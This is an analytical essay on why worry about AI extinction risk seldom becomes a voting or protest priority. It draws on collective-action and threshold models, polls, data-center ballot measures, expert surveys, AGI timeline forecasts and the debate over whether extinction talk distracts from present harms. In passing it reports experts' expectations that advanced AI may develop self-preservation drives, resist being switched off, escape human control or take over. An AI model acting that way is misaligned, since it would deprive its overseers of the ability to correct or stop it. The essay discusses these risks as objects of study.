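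But the competition for voters' attention has also grown. Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years, and YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reports that its importance reached a new high in October. The economy, health care and the Iran war led the list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published five days before the election. AI may well have gained attention during 2026, but none of these polls shows that it overtook any other issue.

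In an April survey of senior congressional staff, 6 percent thought AI or data centers would be among the three issues that mattered most to voters, while 93 percent thought inflation would be (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)).

A large part of the answer must be that people have more pressing problems. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries, concludes that daily experience shapes what people see as their country's main problem more than outside indicators do. This explanation is incomplete, because a person who truly expected AI to kill their children would have good reason to worry about that more than the budget deficit. Either most of the 27 percent do not hold the belief in that way, or something stops them from treating it as a political issue.

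### What one person gains by joining

Mancur Olson's argument about collective action is that each person gains by leaving shared work to others. Suppose a proposed law would make AI safer, and a voter would pay $10,000 to have it. An afternoon of campaigning would cost her $50 in time and bus fares and raise the law's chance of passing by one in a million. Her expected gain is $10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one cent, so if she thinks only of herself, she stays at home.

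If 300 million other people value the law as much as she does, her afternoon is worth one cent to each of them, or $3 million in total. Everyone else faces the same choice, so a country can fail to do something that nearly all its people want, even when the benefit would be worth many thousands of times the effort.

Counting future people makes the gap wider. If the law would also protect nine later generations of the same size, the afternoon is worth about $30 million, but the voter's own share is still one cent. These future people cannot march, sign petitions or donate. The remedies that Olson described for groups of living people don't work for them either, because nobody can collect dues from people who haven't been born. Trade unions could make membership compulsory, and the American Medical Association attracted doctors with members-only journals and help against malpractice suits.

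This calculation explains well why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large one with little at stake per person. In the example, the voter would gain from going out if her effort raised the chance of success by more than one in 200. She could not reasonably expect to have that much influence on a national law, but each of a dozen companies lobbying against it might.

This argument has a serious flaw as an explanation of low salience, though, because telling a pollster that AI is a top issue takes no effort, so nobody saves any by leaving it to others. It has to be combined with an argument the economist Anthony Downs made in 1957. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to spend time learning about policy. A voter may therefore have picked up the idea that AI could end humanity without ever working out what it implies.

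The calculation also predicts less protest than actually happens. If people marched only when the expected gain outweighed the time and effort, almost nobody would have joined the huge nuclear freeze march in New York in 1982. Marchers also get company, pride and the sense of having done their duty, and these do not depend on whether the campaign succeeds. Free-riding also cannot explain why protest comes and goes, since the incentive to leave the work to others was as strong in 1970 as in 1982.

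### Why the same concern can produce a crowd or one protester

Olson's voter decides alone, but in 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model in which people respond to what others do. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will protest alone, and someone with a threshold of 30 waits until 30 others are protesting.

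Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first protester would still start, but nobody would join, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, a change no poll could detect.

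| Change to the original crowd | Average threshold | People who protest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.50 | 100 |
| The person with threshold 1 now has 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| The person with threshold 50 now has 51 | 49.51 | 50 |
| The person with threshold 99 now has 100 | 49.51 | 99 |

The size of the protest depends on where the gap falls and hardly at all on the average. A journalist who saw the lone protester might conclude that the other 99 were apathetic, although almost the same group of people would otherwise have filled the square. An organiser could fill it by finding one person willing to go second, without having to convince 99 people that the danger is real.

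The model may explain why Social Change Lab could find no AI movement in mid-2025 but a coalition could call a national walkout sixteen months later, even if opinion had changed little in between. The economist Timur Kuran used a similar idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

There is some direct evidence that people respond to how many others have already acted. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on the petition website Change.org in which the number of existing signatures affected how well a petition did.

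However, researchers can rarely measure thresholds before a protest, and afterwards they can find a set of thresholds to fit any turnout. Political opportunity has the same weakness as an explanation. The threshold model also assumes that everyone can see how many people have joined, which is reasonable for a protest in a square but not for a movement across a country. It is useful here mainly because it shows that a tiny protest is poor evidence of how much people care, and that a sudden large one does not prove that they have changed their minds. Like the free-rider argument, it concerns action, so it cannot explain why people rank AI low in polls.

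### Does a nearer date make people worry more?

Psychological distance may explain why people who expect a disaster give it little priority. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory in psychology, people picture distant events abstractly and near ones in detail. Someone planning to move house in five years imagines a better life, but a few days before the move, the same person thinks about boxes and the van. Similarly, people may agree that AI could end humanity but think of it too abstractly for it to affect their plans.

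If distance in time were the main obstacle, people should become alarmed when told that the event is close. Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, both political scientists, tested this with 2,440 American adults in March 2024, as described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Depending on the group, the text said this would happen by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group got no date.

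All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how worried they were. They also gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

People who read any of the forecasts of when AI would arrive worried slightly more about unemployment than the control group did, but their support for the policies barely changed. The date itself had little effect. Those who read 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those who read 2060, and only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount compared with the control group.

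Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible. If so, campaigners face a trade-off, because a nearer date makes a danger seem more urgent but also easier to disbelieve. However, they offered this explanation after the fact, and the experiment did not test how credible people found each date. A result can also be significant in one group and not in the others when the groups hardly differ. It is safer to conclude that changing the date made no difference large enough to matter to a campaign.

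The study does not refute the idea of psychological distance, because a date in a paragraph may be too weak to make an event feel close. Someone who reads that AI will take over in two years still sees the same colleagues at the same desks the next morning. The study was also about jobs, which are much easier to picture than extinction. A date could have a stronger effect on worry about extinction, or it could have a weaker one because the claim is harder to believe.

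The Argument's poll suggests that experience shapes opinion more than forecasts do. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI has already affected most. Jain expects opinion about AI to move as it did on abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was already unpopular, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt the Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022.

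This comparison is plausible for job losses, which people can experience before they vote. It is not very reassuring about a catastrophe, because the public would become alarmed only after at least some of the harm had happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, made this point and feared that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue.

### Why AI has not divided the parties

Voters also learn which issues matter from politicians, who have mostly not taken clear sides on AI. In Pew's July survey, 51 percent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, 23 percent agreed with the Republicans and 22 percent with the Democrats. The "neither" share was the highest of the twelve policy areas that Daniller and colleagues report, well above the next highest, the budget deficit, at 33 percent. A voter who is worried about AI but sees no difference between the parties has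 little reason to base their vote on it.

To find out why parties leave the subject alone, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 about automation and AI, mostly in relation to jobs. They first established that a lack of public interest did not fully explain politicians' behavior. In the control group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 percent said they were willing to sign a petition.

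The other participants each read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and support for the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician said the future was uncertain and promised some of both. Participants then gave their views on policy and could choose one of three petitions matching the statements, or none.

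The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign any petition. The optimistic statement lowered demand by 2.6 points and willingness to sign by 3 points, and the balanced statement lowered willingness to sign by 3.5 points.

The statements also did not polarize people. The optimistic statement weakened demand for intervention only among initial pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among initial optimists. Among people who still wanted to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share who chose the balanced petition.

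Battiston and colleagues infer that political parties have little to gain from AI as an issue. A populist party wants a message that unites its supporters and angers its opponents, but messages about AI seem to move people towards the middle. Parties also can't tell who will gain or lose from AI in the long run, so they don't know which voters to court.

This is a reasonable account of why politicians held back, but the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, overstates the results. The two statements that reduced willingness to sign both contained reassurance. The pessimistic statement, the closest to what an AI campaign would use, did not measurably reduce mobilization and made people more likely to want government action. A fairer summary is that reassurance discouraged people slightly and a warning did not mobilize them. When the researchers followed up with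 2,991 participants a couple of months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

The most useful result for campaigners may be the gap between intending to sign a petition and signing it, which did not depend on the statements. Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent said they would sign, but about 3 percent did so on Change.org, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. In the Dutch missile petition of the 1980s, about seven in ten of those who intended to sign did so. The two cases differ in many ways. The survey participants had to finish a questionnaire, click through to another website and sign publicly. The Dutch also had an active peace movement around them, and friends who might ask whether they had signed. The survey participants had nobody to follow up on their intentions, as is true of most people who worry about AI.

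### How attention rises and falls

All of these explanations treat public attention as fairly steady. In 1972 Downs argued that attention to most domestic problems passes through a cycle of five stages. In the first, specialists are alarmed by a problem but the public takes little notice. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. In the third, they realise that a solution would cost a great deal of money or require many of them to give something up. In the fourth, some become discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, so interest declines. In the fifth, another issue has replaced the problem, which now gets only occasional attention, although the agencies and laws created during the excitement usually survive.

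Downs thought this cycle applied only to problems that harm a minority at any one time, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. AI seems to meet the first two conditions, since most people have not yet suffered serious harm from it and many find it useful. The third is doubtful because AI keeps producing new things for journalists to write about, which pollution and poverty seldom did.

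The three waves of protest against nuclear weapons roughly fit Downs's cycle, but not for the reasons he gave. After the test-ban treaty, people lost interest because the danger seemed to be passing, not because they had learned what they would have to give up for disarmament. The cycle describes how public attention often changes better than it explains why, and it can't be used to predict how long a stage will last.

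Concern about extinction from AI looks most like the first stage, when specialists are alarmed but the public has not yet made the problem a priority. Downs assumed that people ignore a problem at this stage because they are not yet aware of it, but the 27 percent have heard of the danger and say they believe in it. A dramatic event could still set off the second stage, but these voters may need something other than more information.

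Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in other issues usually does, partly because people could see and smell pollution and could blame it on a small number of polluters. Both are now true of one part of the AI industry.

### Why data centers are different

AI companies need data centers, large buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The news site Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents were worried about utility bills, water and air pollution.

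National polls had shown similar results. A September poll by Quinnipiac University found that 72 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community and 21 percent supported one. In Gallup's October survey, 30 percent of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, and 47 percent said the same of the situation in Iran. EconoTimes quoted Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, as saying that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

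Free-riding is a smaller problem in a local campaign. Suppose a resident expects a data center to cost her household $3,000 over the years in higher bills and a lower house price. If the town is small enough that an evening of knocking on doors has a one in fifty chance of changing the result, her expected gain is $60, which is more than the $50 her time is worth. In the national example, her expected gain was one cent.

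The harms are also easy to picture and to blame on someone. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic candidate Paige Cognetti ran an advertisement against big companies that had earlier "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess to clean up". *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a reference to a painful period in the state's past. Voters there already knew what it was like when an industry arrived, made its money and left, so they did not have to imagine an unfamiliar kind of harm.

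The local votes therefore fit nearly every explanation and cannot show which one matters most. Compared with extinction, a data center is closer in time and place, concentrates its harms on fewer people, has an identifiable owner, and needs a permit that a local government can refuse. To separate the effects of these differences, a researcher would have to find cases that differed in only one of them, such as a distant project with an obvious culprit.

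People can also vote for a ballot measure without ranking its issue anywhere near the top of their concerns. They are already at the polling station with the question printed in front of them, so they can easily vote against a data center, as many once voted for the nuclear freeze. Gallup's 30 percent is some evidence that data centers matter to voters, but a person who calls one issue extremely important can say the same of five others.

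People can oppose a data center without opposing the development of AI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports CNBC figures showing that nearly 55 percent of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent favoured a pause. Yet 40 percent opposed a data center within ten miles of their home, and only 29 percent supported one. Many of these opponents would presumably accept a data center in another county.

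## How do divisions among experts weaken a campaign?

Most people must rely on experts to judge the danger from advanced AI, and the experts disagree widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award for work on the methods behind today's AI, puts it at effectively zero. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)".

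Researchers also disagree about whether AI's present or future harms deserve more attention. This divides people who might otherwise campaign together, and disagreement about the size of the danger gives the public a reason to wait.

### Two pictures of AI

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people to find out why the estimates differ so much. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About one in ten replied, for a sample of 111. Two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent on AI safety.

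Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. Some 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The survey also found that 42 percent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. A campaigner and a sceptic could both quote these results accurately and leave opposite impressions.

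Respondents who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always switch them off, to consider talk of catastrophe overblown, and to want AGI sooner. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". The groupings are loose, since Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation reached 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

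Many respondents knew little about the ideas that worry safety researchers. For example, about 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew the safety literature were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

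Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. If so, campaigners could reduce it by explaining the research better. But the causation could equally run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field's experiment also provides no clear evidence that better explanations would help. Each respondent read one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI misuse, and then rated the statements again. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. Only 87 people completed this step, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

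The sample of safety researchers is even smaller. Every average Field reports for them is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests a sample of seven, and Field recruited most of them through the fellowship that funded the survey. The survey is therefore better evidence of how academics think than of the gap between academics and safety researchers. It is consistent with a much larger survey that Field cites, by the research group AI Impacts, in which about 40 percent of respondents saw more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

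More facts might not settle the argument over existential risk from AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces 40 percent of the disagreements to causal models (people's ideas of what leads to what), 26 percent to forecasts and only 19 percent to facts. Researchers may not be able to check a causal model of a superintelligent system until someone has built such a system.

### Forecasts that are decades apart

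Experts disagree just as widely about when the most capable systems will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel of specialists made in April and May 2026. It used a demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert's best guess for the year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

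In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a far earlier date for a somewhat different milestone. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI itself.

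*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to the same findings. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Many others remained sceptical. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

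Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. AI could replace the best AI researchers years before it outperformed nearly every lawyer, accountant and architect at an affordable price, so a person could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2040. Timing also contributes, because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered half a year before the others. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI model would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed METR had already reported a model at 3.1 hours. This is a reason to give the panel's later dates less weight, though progress on software tasks may not carry over to every office job.

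Forecasters also revise their dates. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, pushed back their AGI forecasts during 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but this is awkward for a campaign that has publicized a date, because opponents can quote the old one.

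The spread of experts' predicted dates may do little harm in itself, since a nearer date did not make people significantly more worried in Menon and Zhang's experiment. A bigger problem may be that experts who expect powerful AI do not necessarily fear it. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5 percent of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. A campaign that tells people to trust the experts would therefore direct many of them to someone more optimistic about AI than they are.

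### What people do when they hear that experts agree

Climate researchers have studied how expert agreement affects the public more closely than anyone else. Many of them use the "gateway belief" model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed. In this model, people who learn that nearly all scientists agree first correct their estimate of the agreement. They then become more likely to believe that climate change is real and caused by humans, and to worry about it, which makes them more willing to support public action. Earlier evidence came mostly from surveys, which could not show causation, so *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* tested the model experimentally.

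The broadest test so far is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which had 10,527 participants. On average, they thought that about 85 percent of climate scientists agreed that human-caused climate change is happening, when the true figure is at least 97 percent. One group then read the true figure, another read it together with the finding that 88 percent of the scientists surveyed called climate change a crisis, and a control group read neither.

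The researchers measured the effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A *d* of 0 means the message had no effect. At a *d* of 0.47, the average person who read the message scores higher than about 68 percent of the control group, and at 0.05, about 52 percent.

| What the 97 percent message was meant to change | Effect (*d*) | Share of the control group below the average reader |
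|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68 percent |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54 percent |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52 percent |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52 percent |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51 percent |

The effect shrinks with each step from learning of the scientists' consensus to wanting action, and there was weak evidence of no direct effect on support for public action. Also telling participants that 88 percent of the scientists called climate change a crisis made no further difference to worry or support for action. The samples were not representative, since two-thirds of participants had a university degree, and a single short message is a weak intervention. Still, this is about as favourable a case as a campaign could hope for, because the consensus is real and nearly unanimous, and most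 people underestimate it.

News that experts disagree may reduce support for a campaign more than news that they agree increases it. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Aklin and Urpelainen, in which people who read that 80 percent of scientists agreed were less willing to support environmental policies than people who read that 98 percent did. Although 80 percent is a large majority, it evidently left enough doubt to lower support.

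A truthful message about AI would report a level of agreement closer to 80 percent than to 98. The most favourable figure in Field's survey is the 77 percent who thought researchers should be concerned, and nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not reply. Whether publicising that number would help depends on what people already assume. It would raise the estimate of someone who thought half of AI experts were concerned, but someone who thought nearly all of them were would lower their estimate and might end up less worried than before.

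Public opinion does not always follow expert opinion, however. In a Pew Research Center survey described in *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, 88 percent of scientists thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, but only 37 percent of American adults did. Expert messages still have some influence. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reports an experiment in which people read that scientific agreement was high or low, and their beliefs about the safety of modified food shifted with their view of the consensus. But if most of the public would not call modified food safe even when experts overwhelmingly disagreed with the campaign against it, division among experts need not defeat a campaign.

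Campaigners can also use the disagreement to their advantage. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about AI, and LeCun differ so much in their assessments that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. They suggest that such uncertainty may be a reason for more drastic precautions. If two engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was about to collapse, most drivers would take another route until the engineers agreed. This argument is sensible, but it works best when people have little to give up. People who expect AI to cure diseases or make them richer will want better evidence before they forgo those benefits, and Aklin and Urpelainen's result suggests that many people treat disagreement as a reason to wait.

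### Real disagreement and manufactured doubt

Climate campaigners have also faced disagreement that was largely invented. Logemann and colleagues studied the effect of one well-known example, the Oregon petition, which fact-checkers have debunked. Its website says that 31,487 American scientists, 9,029 of them with doctorates, have signed a statement disputing human-caused climate change.

Logemann and colleagues reanalysed two experiments with American participants. In one, 207 people read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree, and a week later half of them saw the petition. Those who saw it estimated the agreement at 83 percent on average, compared with 90 percent among the others. In the other experiment, with 755 people, the estimates were 63 percent with the petition and 72 percent without it. People who had seen the petition also supported action slightly less, at 5.24 on a seven-point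 scale compared with 5.44, whereas the honest message in the 27-country test produced no measurable rise. The comparison is rough because the participants and methods differed, but it suggests that spreading doubt may be easier than removing it.

Manufactured doubt misrepresents what specialists think. Without its sponsors and misleading petitions, the public would see that almost all climate scientists agree. Most of the disagreement about AI would remain, because scepticism about AI risk is not confined to people with a product to sell. In Field's survey, academics scored 3.27 out of 5 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, which is on the sceptical side of the midpoint. People in industry scored 3.57, but with only about 14 industry respondents, the difference means little.

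Not all of the AI companies' interests favour playing down the danger, either. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies typically minimised the risks of their products. Some heads of AI companies have publicly warned that their technology could cause human extinction, which creates its own problems of trust. A company could still exploit the honest disagreement among experts, for example by paying to publicise the sceptics it finds most useful. Campaigners could fairly criticise that sponsorship, but it would not show that the sceptics were wrong.

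Citing a scientific consensus, the usual answer to public doubt, works only when experts agree. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* recommends it as a response to attempts to politicise science "when a scientific consensus exists". If a campaign claims a consensus where experts really do disagree, it is spreading misinformation itself, and any journalist can expose it by calling a few of them.

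AI campaigners have often tried to show agreement with an open letter. The best known is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. Their signatures showed that serious people held this view, which was valuable because many then thought it was science fiction.

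An open letter cannot show what share of experts agree, because it counts only the people who sign. The Oregon petition, which disputes the danger of human-caused warming, has far more names than most letters about AI. Nearly all scientists could still disagree with it, because it doesn't record how many declined to sign. The 97 percent figure for agreement on human-caused warming is better evidence of consensus because researchers examined the published literature, including papers that might have disagreed.

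The sentence about extinction also hides differences among its signatories. It gives no probability, date or remedy, so someone who sees a 1 percent chance of extinction this century could sign it alongside someone who expects disaster within five years. That breadth helped to collect signatures, but it also meant that the signatories could disagree as soon as a government asked them what to do. A letter with a specific demand would avoid this problem, though it would probably attract fewer names.

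Climate scientists reached agreement through decades of measurements, published disputes and joint assessments, which gave doubters results they could check. AI researchers might reach agreement in a similar way if experiments settled some of the questions in Field's survey, such as whether advanced systems resist being switched off. A letter can lead people to look for such evidence sooner, but it cannot replace the evidence.

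### The distraction argument

The statement on extinction also angered researchers who work on the harm that AI already does. A few weeks later, an editorial in the scientific journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on the ethics of AI, saw the talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who were also investing heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues combine these and similar criticisms into an argument with two premises:

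1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer the debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI does today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk does distract from that harm.

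El Louadi (2025) makes the case more forcefully in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that money and political attention go to systems that do not exist. On this account, the largest companies escape competition and privacy rules by presenting themselves as the only people who can keep AI safe, and the public comes to accept surveillance and job losses as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. El Louadi builds on Meredith Whittaker, who described computing power in the hands of "three or four companies that answer to no one".

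Part of El Louadi's argument relied on the claim that AI had never shown any sign of driving its own improvement. That part is weaker now, because a year later METR attributed most of the acceleration at a leading company to AI. But the complaint about power does not depend on that claim. A few companies could use fear of a future disaster to avoid regulation whether or not the disaster was coming.

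Swoboda and colleagues reply to each part of the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives dominate debates about AI policy, but rich industries are usually prominent in policy debates, and many academics and campaigners also signed the statement on extinction. Companies often respond to present harms because those harms damage their brands. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline.

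One example in the reply about politicians is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024 signed several bills about existing problems such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always a fixed quantity because worry about one danger from a technology can lead people to look at its other dangers. They cite a 2023 analysis in which public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, and organisations in the field kept receiving funding, after extinction became a popular topic.

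These replies are strongest against the claim that talk of extinction caused the investment boom or the executives' influence. They are weaker against the more modest claim that present-harm researchers still received attention and money, but less than they would otherwise have had. A rising total cannot rule that out, because interest in AI of every kind was growing at the time. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some distraction and that the two camps might choose different policies. For example, a regulator worried about biased decisions might tell companies to clean up their training data, which might do nothing about a system that escapes human control. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

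### Do headlines about extinction crowd out other worries?

Experiments can test one version of the distraction argument, which concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in the first half of 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

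Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter.

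The headlines about extinction did what one would expect. They raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about the public, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The results for those were mixed:

| Effect of extinction headlines on views of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
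|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (five-point scale) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (ten-point scale) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| They would matter if they happened (ten-point scale) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the chance that some would look significant by luck. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction argument, came very close to significance. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, so it was probably a fluke or at most a fragile effect. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

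This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about biased or intrusive AI. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that a debate about distant dangers does not "automatically" draw concern away from current ones, which is a better summary than the "do not distract" of the paper's title. The main measures were ratings, and a person can give both dangers ten out of ten, but newspapers, foundations and parliaments have to choose because their space, money and time are limited.

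Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to the public agenda, funding, regulators' attention and whose expertise counts. The design could not have tested these effects because Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines, a choice editors ordinarily make. If a newspaper has room for five articles about AI each week and starts giving three of them to extinction, readers may care as much as ever about wrongful arrests but read about fewer of them.

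Warnings about future AI could also draw money and lawmakers' time away from present harms. A foundation with $10 million for AI might pay for research on controlling future systems instead of legal help for people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused benefits, even if its staff care about both. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow the same funders, newspapers and legislative committees over several years and estimate what they would have done without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues' examples from 2023 and 2024 are a start, but they show only that present harms stayed on the agenda.

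Some politicians have adopted the criticism. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The quarrel can weaken a campaign by letting legislators who prefer not to act on extinction risk cite respected AI researchers as their reason, without mentioning the industry.

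### Can the two camps agree?

Whether people see the extinction debate as a distraction depends largely on how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance near zero will consider time spent on it wasted, while someone who puts it at 10 percent will find it hard to justify spending time on anything else. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the *Nature* editorial, sums up the usual answer from people who worry about extinction, which is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That principle is sound, but it doesn't determine how to divide a budget between an uncertain catastrophe and harm that is certainly happening. The two camps may therefore keep accusing each other of bad priorities for as long as they disagree about the size of the risk.

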